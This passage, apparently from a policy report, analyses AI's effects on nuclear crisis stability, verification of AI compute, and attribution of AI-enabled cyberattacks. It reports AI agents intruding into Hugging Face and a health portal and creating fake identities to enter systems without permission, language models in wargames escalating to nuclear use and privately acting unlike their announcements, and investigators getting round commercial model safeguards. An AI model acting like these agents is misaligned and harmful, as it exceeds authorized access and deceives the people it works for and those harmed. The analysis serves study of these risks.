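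The experiment had only 29 players, so it could have missed a small or moderate difference. It also tested uncertainty about AI in general, whereas Fearon's argument concerns mistaken confidence about who would win. The players' wish to talk is still mildly encouraging, because it suggests that experienced officials may treat ignorance of a rival's AI as a reason for caution.

### Less time and fewer ways back

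Once a crisis starts, AI can also change how governments make decisions. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries more about AI advice than about machines that launch missiles on their own. Commanders short of time may receive a list of responses generated by an algorithm and never consider others. They may also trust the machine over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm. An officer with less time and a more convincing warning might have passed it on.

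A government can go further and automate retaliation with a "dead hand". In Schelling's terms, this makes the threat more credible because nobody can back out of it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that automated nuclear threats may gain credibility because they reduce human control. In the example of the port, an ally that would retaliate with a probability of only 0.2 fails to deter the attack. An automatic system might raise that probability to 0.95. But if the system has a 1% chance each year of firing by mistake, it has about a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 30 years. The rival would then have less assurance that it will be spared if it shows restraint.

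Faster systems are more dangerous when two governments understand deterrence differently. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) examines this problem in Russia. It focuses on inadvertent escalation, in which one side deliberately does something without realizing that the other will see it as a step towards war. This can happen even when the systems on both sides work as designed.

The Russian term for strategic deterrence, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, means something closer to restraining or holding back. It covers active measures in peacetime as well as threats of retaliation, and combines nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, cyber operations and efforts to influence what an opponent believes. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also calls for keeping adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation, while Western strategists generally prefer clearer signals.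 An American AI system built on American assumptions could therefore classify a Russian move intended to hold NATO back as preparation for an attack. Human analysts already make this mistake, and Zatsepina argues that AI could repeat it faster and make it seem objective.

Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. The Soviet Union and the United States also avoided nuclear war despite having different ideas of deterrence. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, which draws on interviews, a workshop and scenario exercises, reaches a more limited conclusion. It finds that using AI does not in itself make nuclear war more or less likely, because governments respond mainly to the choice of target, the damage and the casualties. However, the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for mistakes.

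### When language models play the leaders

Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, tested how AI systems behave in a simulated nuclear crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, three language models from 2025, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in a scenario loosely based on the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

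Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the rival's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and informed only that model. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline.

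The study became known for a figure of 95%. In Payne's paper, this is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts, posturing and demonstrations in which nobody uses a weapon against the enemy. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* treated it as the share in which models decided to use nuclear weapons. That may be close to the truth for battlefield weapons, since the article quotes Payne as saying that almost all games involved them, but all-out nuclear war was much rarer.

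| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used battlefield nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The percentages in the last row represent three cases of all-out war. The program's accidents caused the two involving GPT-5.2, and Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in the third.

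Nuclear threats seldom worked. Payne could see the opponent's next move after 268 nuclear-level actions, and the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though Payne acknowledges that the two sets of games also used different scenarios.

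One of his more surprising claims is that credible threats on both sides sped up escalation. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, and the game reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But when GPT-5.2 played itself, the two sides were just as credible and the game lasted 40 turns. Each pairing played only one game, which is too little evidence to overturn the usual view that credible threats deter.

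The setting probably encouraged aggression as well. Payne's prompts described one of the leaders as tolerant of risk, and a model that lost too much territory lost the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players handle a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players found peaceful ways out until the researchers gave one side an explicit objective. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, but their result suggests that the instructions may explain much of the behaviour.

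An essay in War on the Rocks calls it a category error to treat games between language models as wargames, because wargames are meant to study how people think in a conflict. Games between models show how models behave, but not whether human leaders would behave similarly. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) addressed that question by giving a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 107 national security experts and to older language models. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario.

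Payne's concern is also about advice. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios, but armed forces already use language models to support decisions. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) notes that the US military used Claude during its January raid on Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. An adviser that never suggests a concession could do harm even if a human makes every decision. This bias may be fairly easy to correct. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that simple changes by the user made models' advice less escalatory, and warned against calling the models inherently escalatory or de-escalatory. But a government would first have to notice the bias, which may be hard, since GPT-5.2 looked restrained until it faced a deadline.

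### Better warning and better advice

AI could also make a crisis safer. Zatsepina reviews proposals to use it to detect threats more reliably, help leaders understand what an adversary fears, and let them practise difficult decisions in realistic exercises. She doubts that states trust each other enough for these proposals to work. CSIS adds that wars are rare, so an algorithm trained on past behaviour would probably classify a rival's extra surveillance flights as routine. For the same reason, it might be slow to recognize a real surprise attack.

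More accurate warning does not always make war less likely. Suppose that on any day of a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a surprise attack. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of days without an attack. When it sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 9%. If AI cuts false alarms tenfold, an alarm means about a 50% chance of attack. Ellsberg's "critical risk" is the chance of attack above which leaders would rather strike first than wait. Suppose it is 10% for leaders whose bombers are exposed on a few airfields. They would ignore an alarm from the old system but strike first on one from the new system, even though about half of those alarms would still be false. Leaders whose missiles are safe on submarines might have a critical risk of 90%, and would wait in both cases. Better warning is therefore much safer for a state with a secure second-strike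 capability.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues instead that AI is mainly useful for exploring how a crisis might develop. He gives a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and runs scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030 hundreds of times. In these runs, countries tend to use nuclear weapons when they are about to lose a conventional war, before their survival is at stake, and the use usually remains limited. Keay notes that human exercises led him to similar conclusions, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because he had given the model lessons from wargames.

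Strategists have very few real nuclear crises to learn from, and Keay hopes that simulations will help fill the gap. Zatsepina notes that governments have kept many close calls secret, so AI may be trained on a record with large gaps, and its output may not show that anything is missing. Simulations can expose a plan's hidden assumptions, but they don't add facts about how frightened leaders behave.

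### What governments have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes this as evidence of a growing international consensus. The principle rules out the automatic retaliation described earlier, but does not cover the warnings and advice a leader receives before deciding. Kimball argues that states have no agreed definitions and no way of holding each other to the principle. He suggests technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear use. He also wants states to stop planning for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time to check whether a warning is real.

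The United States and China went further in September 2026. After Xi's summit with Donald Trump in Washington, they announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese government calls it an "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the announcement does not imply that either country has superintelligence.

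Neither the US nor China explained what would count as an incident, how their AI hotline would work or which agency would run it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which relayed a report by the Russian broadcaster RT. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Hundreds of agents built with OpenAI models have already penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

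Payne's simulated accidents show why such a channel could be useful, since the opponent saw only the violent act and could not tell that it was unintended. A message saying "this was an accident" would help, but a deliberate attacker could send the same message. The message is more believable if the sender gives something up, for example by shutting down the agents responsible or sharing records of what they did. An early warning is also more believable than a late excuse, because a deliberate attacker would lose the benefit of surprise by alerting its victim. A government can give an early warning only if the company whose AI caused the incident tells it quickly. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on.

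## Verifying what a rival is building

A government that relies on a hotline learns only what its rival chooses to tell it. It has to check for itself to know when to sabotage a rival's AI project, as MAIM requires, or whether the rival is keeping a promise to hold back. Verification means checking that a state is doing what it says. For AI, this involves finding the sites with enough computing power to matter and working out what their owners use them for.

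### What outsiders can observe

So few factories make advanced AI chips that outsiders can trace most of the chips through public records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Locating the chips is harder, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could hide. Chip purchases show how much computing a country could do, but not what it uses the chips for.

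A large data centre is hard to hide. Nearly all its electricity becomes heat, so it needs cooling equipment that satellites can see, and utility records show a heavy load that hardly changes between day and night. Both signs are weaker at smaller sites. The table, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, gives size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would do the same work.

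| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, unusual on a small building | 335 to 1,325 worldwide |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

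Joshua Clymer's program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government can also hide a site deliberately, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a country could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, though only under demanding conditions. Such a site would be hard to find once built, but maintenance work might reveal it. Data centres in old mines would be much easier to maintain.

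Companies use the same chips to train new models and to answer customers' questions, so finding a data centre does not reveal what it is computing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) propose telling the two apart with a power meter. During training, all the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that answering questions does not produce.

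In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator could blur the rhythm by varying the work done in each step. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but with a full day of data the method still detected at least 87% of the runs. The false-alarm rate for a day of data was 0.1%, so inspectors watching 1,000 innocent sites would get about one false alarm a day. Small-scale tests suggested that the disguise would also increase the compute needed for training by 93% to 267%. However, Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm. The meter has to be on the site's power supply, so a foreign government would normally need permission to install it.

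Intelligence agencies can also watch who is hiring AI researchers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier AI, few enough for agencies to notice such hiring. Published models show only the minimum a company can do, since it may have better ones it has not released. Only a source inside the project is likely to reveal that AI systems have taken over the research, which is Hendrycks's proposed threshold for sabotage.

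### Whether progress stays hidden until late

In his AI Frontiers essay on MAIM's observability problem, Jason Ross Arnold argues that the signs governments watch most closely may be poor measures of progress towards superintelligence. Governments can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data is much harder to see. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model needed far less money and infrastructure than leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The episode is good evidence that a government can misjudge a rival's progress. It is weaker evidence that superintelligence could arrive unseen, because DeepSeek published R1 and the model did not give China a decisive lead.

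Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret the signs. There is also a lot to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites. Information that shows how far a rival has got may also help the spy's country catch up, so the rival cannot easily tell monitoring from theft.

If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, American officials might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. They might also miss a new model design that did threaten them. A government that fears missing a breakthrough more than it fears a mistaken attack may strike on weak evidence. This could lead to what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which each side is more likely to strike first because it fears the other will.

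Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make conflict more likely in any race to superintelligence, and that a recursion would last long enough for rivals to notice it. They add that governments will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage could give them one.

They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but this doesn't make a mistaken attack any less likely. Poor information is also more dangerous under a doctrine that calls for governments to act on it than under Mazarr's plan for surviving an attack. The argument about inspections is more promising, if inspectors can find what spies and satellites miss.

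### Tools for checking an agreement

A chip register would record each AI chip from the factory to the data centre that installs it, showing how many chips a country has and where they should be. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A state could still conceal chips it bought before the register began or divert new ones on the way to their declared destination, but a secret factory for frontier chips is not realistic at present. The register would reveal a country's total computing capacity and could give its rivals a list of targets. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register, but no international one exists yet.

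Location checks would test whether chips are where they are registered. A server in a known place sends a coded message, and the chip replies using a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. The check exposes few secrets because it gives only a rough position. It does not show what the chip is computing, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Hendrycks and colleagues consider adding location checks to chips a well-defined technical task, and think it is harder to get governments to enforce the rules. Rival states do not yet check each other's chips this way.

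On-site inspectors could learn much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote, would require continuous verification at declared data centres, using methods such as cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and controls built into the chips. If inspectors could not be confident about what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft points to American meat plants, which may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present.

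Inspecting a declared data centre can show that it is doing permitted work, but not that no undeclared ones exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, therefore adds inspections to look for undeclared clusters. It also borrows two practices from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites: using cameras that show whether they have been tampered with, and checking that a building matches its declared design.

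An operator could also pass off forbidden training as permitted work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests giving inspectors temporary access to a site's code so they can learn to recognize approved work from power and network measurements. This may well fail against a state determined to deceive them. Inspectors might also see code, hardware and customers' data that companies and armed forces want to protect. No country accepts foreign inspection of this kind for AI. Perhaps the closest working model is the American nuclear industry, where a federal regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every power plant since 1978.

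AI inspectors could expose fewer secrets than human inspectors, who would remember what they saw and might pass it on. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI system that reads a project's code and commands on site and reports only whether the project complies. Scher notes that outsiders would have to confirm that the review takes place every time it should, and that they would need an AI that is good at the job, that the operator cannot trick, and that is not undermining verification itself. Both governments would also have to trust whoever trained it, since a hidden flaw could cause it to leak secrets or hide violations. Programmers already use AI to look for bugs in code, but Hendrycks and colleagues call the version for arms control "speculative but increasingly plausible".

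### How likely detection has to be

None of these tools is certain to catch a violator, but deterrence does not require certainty. Suppose a state gains G from breaking an agreement if nobody notices and loses L if someone does, and let d be the probability of detection. The state breaks the agreement if

(1 − d) × G > d × L

so deterrence requires

d > G / (G + L)

If G is 30 and L is 70, a detection probability above 30% is enough. If G is 90 and L is 10, it has to be above 90%. An agreement about superintelligence may be closer to the second case, because the potential gain is so large. Governments can either improve detection or increase the loss. Detection here also takes away the gain, because the other side can stop the project or resume its own, whereas in the earlier formula for deterrence by punishment the attacker kept its gain and suffered afterwards.

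False accusations make deterrence harder. Suppose a state that keeps the agreement still has a 20% chance of suffering the same loss because its rival misreads the evidence. With G at 30 and L at 70, it loses an average of 14 by complying, and the detection probability needed to deter it rises from 30% to 44%. This is the assurance problem again. The false positives Arnold describes can start an unnecessary conflict, and they also give states less reason to comply.

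Detection also has to come in time. Suppose spies and inspectors detect violations at a rate of 0.1 a month. The chance that they detect one within t months is

1 − e^(−0.1 × t)

which is 70% over twelve months and 18% over two. In the example where deterrence requires 30%, this monitoring would deter a secret project that needs a year but not one that needs two months. Deterring the shorter project would take a rate of about 0.18 a month.

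### Why the time to respond shrinks

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to a pause in frontier AI. A leading country and a follower six months behind both stop making their AI more capable, while safety research continues. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower catches up. At the start of the pause, the leader has twelve months to do this, twice its original lead, because the follower makes most of its early progress by absorbing the leader's ideas and has fewer left to absorb as it gets closer.

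Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. The later a secret project starts, therefore, the less time it needs to catch up, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. The window falls to 8.6 months after a year of the pause and to 5.7 months after two years.

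In Gan's main example, a country gains 0.7 by cheating undetected and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so by the formula above the detection probability has to reach 32%. To reach 32% within a shrinking window, the monthly detection rate has to rise from 0.032 at the start to 0.067 after two years. The cost of monitoring rises too, and at month 18.9 it equals the countries' entire gain from cooperating. After that, they would rather race than pay for verification.

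| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower also matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

A closer contest leaves less time. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and in the main example no agreement can begin. The pause that prompted Gan's paper, from the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, would last much longer than any of these periods. In that scenario, the United States and China stop frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040.

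The agreement relies on the threat that a country that catches a cheater will restart its own AI development and return to a race. Fear of a race makes a pause attractive, but it can also make this threat hard to believe. Gan also tests the scenario's much higher risks, where racing from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than restart, even after catching the follower cheating, so the threat would not deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes racing less dangerous, and the agreement becomes workable from about month 6 to month 10.

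These dates should not guide a real negotiation. Gan says no evidence guides some of the values countries place on survival and control, and presents the numbers as illustrations. The main example also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive, although the same calculations show the leader finishing first if it restarts on schedule. The conclusion that growing compute shortens the time to respond is more reliable. It also suggests that countries could stop adding chips during the pause, a remedy Gan does not model. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include limits on chip production.

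### When counting chips is not enough

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the usual argument that verification can be based on compute because frontier AI needs enormous amounts of it and computing on that scale is detectable. Both reasons weaken as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need fewer than 10,000 in under four years, and satellites might no longer find it.

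Much of the research behind better algorithms already uses too little computing power to be detected. Scher cites a finding that developers made around half of the innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret programme would eventually have to test its ideas on more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

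A state could make a large training job harder to locate by dividing it among many small data centres that each look ordinary. Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that tracking chips from the factory and encouraging whistleblowers would still help, since neither depends on spotting a large building. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, so a large secret project would risk being reported by anyone it hired.

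A project in which AI systems did the research would need far fewer people and so have fewer potential informants. Scher notes that AI systems, especially small ones that run on consumer hardware, are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. Signs from staff would therefore weaken at about the point where MAIM's supporters most want a warning. But governments can monitor AI systems much more closely than people without raising the same legal and moral objections. For example, inspectors could restrict declared chips to running approved models. This would make it much harder to use those chips for forbidden research, but would not affect chips that inspectors had never found.

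### Lessons from nuclear inspection

A rival's nuclear capacity is easier to measure than its AI capacity. A stock of enriched uranium limits how many bombs a country can make from it, but the number of chips in a data centre sets no fixed limit on how capable a model can become. A data centre can also switch from serving customers to training a new model without any change to the building.

Even so, verification was a serious obstacle to nuclear agreements. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to support a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The number mattered because instruments could not reliably distinguish small underground tests from earthquakes. Later that year the two countries settled for a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under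 water, but not underground.

Governments may not use the inspection rights they have. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever made such a demand. Nuclear agreements such as the ABM Treaty relied heavily on what each side could see for itself. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop comparable ways to monitor a rival's AI compute without its cooperation.

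States could model a limited AI agreement on the 1963 treaty, restricting large training runs, which they have a reasonable chance of detecting, and leaving small experiments alone. This would be easier to verify than a complete halt. But algorithms would keep improving through the permitted experiments, so the limit on training runs would have to fall over time, towards sizes that are much harder to detect.

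## Attributing an attack that used AI

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, confidently enough to respond. Deterrence by punishment depends on attribution, as in the port example. An arms inspector knows which country's promise to check, but a government that has suffered a cyberattack may not know which country to suspect, or whether any country was involved.

### The machine, the operator and the sponsor

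Investigators need to know which machine an attack came from, who was operating it, and which government or group, if any, the operator was working for. Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, intruders took sensitive data from American military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses this case, known as Solar Sunrise, as an example of blaming the wrong attacker.

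Investigators look for the machine by following network records kept by the victim and by internet companies. Attackers usually route their traffic through rented or hijacked computers, so the trail often ends at a bystander. Analysts try to identify the operator by comparing the code, targets and working hours with those of earlier attacks, and by looking for mistakes such as a reused account. Finding the sponsor usually takes intelligence, such as an intercepted message or an informant, and a judgement about who wanted the result. American investigators of the Titan Rain intrusions had trouble establishing who was responsible after they traced the machines. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* notes that experts suspected the Chinese government, but that Chinese civilians acting on their own, or another country imitating China, could also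 have been responsible.

Attackers exploit this uncertainty with false flags, clues meant to incriminate someone else. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. A state can also pose as an individual. Investigators first blamed the 2016 theft of Democratic Party emails on a lone Romanian hacker, and later concluded that Russian agencies had been posing as him.

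### What AI changes

Analysts study an operator's habits because people find habits hard to change. A language model can write code in another group's style, add comments in fluent Korean or Persian, and work at any hour. Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that, in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent created fake online identities to get into systems it had no permission to enter. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that AI attacks are new in their speed and autonomy, but that the individual moves are familiar. Familiar moves do little to help an analyst identify the attacker, because two groups running the same model would probably leave similar traces.

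AI also lengthens the list of suspects. A long and skilful intrusion used to suggest a trained team, often backed by a government. Once a small group can rent or download a model with those skills, investigators can rule out far fewer people based on how skilful an attack was.

The attacks are faster too, though AI helps investigators keep up. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to explain. They used language models to reconstruct the intrusion in hours instead of the usual days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They first tried commercial models, but the safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests, so they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves. But faster analysis only helps with evidence the victim already has, which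 is mostly about what happened inside its own network.

The company that runs the AI is often the best new source for the operator's identity. It may have a record of every instruction the attackers typed if they used its model over the internet. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no such record outside their control.

### How sure a government can be

Analysts can use Bayes' rule to combine their earlier suspicions with new evidence. Suppose a government has three suspects and, from their past behaviour, gives A a 50% chance of being responsible, B 30% and C 20%. It then finds code in A's usual style. It estimates the chance of finding such code at 80% if A is guilty, 30% if B is, and 20% if C is. Multiplying each suspect's starting probability by the chance of the evidence gives 0.40, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.53. The probability that A is responsible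 is now 0.40 / 0.53, or about 75%.

Now suppose AI makes A's style easy to copy, so the same code would appear with probability 0.6 if either B or C were guilty.

| Suspect | Before the evidence | After it, if A's style is hard to copy | After it, if A's style is easy to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 75% | 57% |
| B | 30% | 17% | 26% |
| C | 20% | 8% | 17% |

Whether this matters depends on how sure the government has to be. Let R be the value of punishing the real culprit, M the harm from punishing an innocent country, and b the probability that the suspect is guilty. Retaliation is worthwhile if

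b × R > (1 − b) × M

which means that b has to exceed M / (R + M). With R at 30 and M at 70, the threshold is 70%. The government would retaliate against A at 75% but not at 57%, so easier imitation can protect A even when A is guilty and has made no effort to hide.

A longer list of suspects makes attribution less certain. If analysts also allow a 20% chance that the culprit is some group they have never heard of, and scale the other three suspects down to 40%, 24% and 16%, the probability that A is guilty falls to 47% when everyone can copy its style. Evidence that is hard to fake can more than offset this. Suppose the government has only the three original suspects and easily copied code, but also intercepts a message that it would have a 50% chance of finding if A were guilty and a 5% chance if not. The probability that A is guilty then rises from 57% to 93%. As AI makes code and writing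 style less reliable as evidence, governments will probably depend more on intercepts and informants. They are reluctant to reveal these sources, so they may be sure of the culprit but unable to convince their allies.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues built a model in which one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack. The defender sees imperfect evidence, or none, and decides whom to punish. It can make three kinds of mistake: a false alarm, a missed attack, or blaming the wrong attacker. A potential attacker goes ahead if

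gain > (chance of punishment if it attacks − chance if it does not) × cost of punishment

The chance of punishment without attacking comes from false alarms, which weaken deterrence through the assurance problem described earlier.

Their main finding is that one country's aggression encourages the others. Suppose suspect A in the three-suspect example becomes more aggressive, changing the starting probabilities to 70%, 18% and 12%. Given the same evidence as before, B's probability of guilt falls from 17% to about 8%. Because suspicion shifts to A, B has less to fear and attacks more. Governments therefore cannot deter their rivals one at a time. Alexander Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States automatically blamed Russia and China for every cyberattack, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

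Better detection can weaken deterrence. Suppose A and B each attack ten times and leave identical traces. The defender detects eight of A's attacks but only two of B's. A is therefore responsible for 80% of the attacks it detects, so a defender that punishes a suspect when it is at least 70% sure will punish A. Better sensors then let it detect eight of B's attacks too. Now A is responsible for only half of the detected attacks, and the defender punishes nobody. A would attack more often, until it became the likelier suspect again. AI monitoring could have this effect if it found many more intrusions without showing who was behind them.

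Seeking more certainty about who attacked can also weaken deterrence. Suppose a defender detects 100 attacks with similar evidence, 75 by A and 25 by B, and punishes A for all of them. A better investigation then proves A's guilt in 45 cases. Of the other 55, A carried out 30 and B 25, so A is only about 55% likely to be guilty in each, and the defender doesn't punish anyone for them. A's chance of being punished for a detected attack has fallen from 100% to 60%. However, the defender no longer punishes A for B's attacks, which may be worth more than the lost deterrence.

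In the model, some improvements always help, including fewer false alarms and better detection that leaves the attacker just as identifiable as before. More surprisingly, it also helps to miss an attack instead of blaming the wrong country for it, because evidence against a country becomes more trustworthy when attacks by others no longer produce it.

Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender deters better if it can commit to a policy in advance. Under the best policy, the defender punishes some clearly attributed attacks more harshly than it otherwise would, but may respond less to very ambiguous ones. It focuses on the adversaries that punishment deters most, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds that a defender can sometimes deter attacks by signalling its ability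 to retaliate, even when its attribution is poor.

All this assumes that somebody weighed the gains and decided to attack. In two of the three best-documented cases involving AI agents, nobody did.

### Three cases from 2025 and 2026

| | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main event | September 2025 | 11–13 July 2026 | 19 June 2026 in Australia |
| Victim learned of it | Anthropic warned the victims it identified | By 16 July | 11 September |
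| AI company learned of it | Mid-September 2025 | 19–20 July | By 12 August |
| Public learned of it | 13 November 2025 | 16 July; the culprit on 21 July | 24 September |
| Records that identified the culprit | Anthropic's | OpenAI's, matched with Hugging Face's | OpenAI's |

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group that used the company's Claude models for espionage. The group tried to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions. The company closed the group's accounts, informed the authorities, and said with high confidence that the Chinese state had sponsored the group.

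Anthropic could see the operators' instructions, so it had excellent evidence about what they were doing and how. It would have seen none of this if they had used an open-weight model. Anthropic did not publish the evidence for Chinese sponsorship in a form that outsiders could check. A government relying on the victims' records might have linked the intrusions to a group it already knew, but would have struggled to tell how much of the work an AI had done.

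Hugging Face, the victim, found the attack first. It announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know which model had powered the agents. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. According to people familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed its agents' role well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had learned of it.

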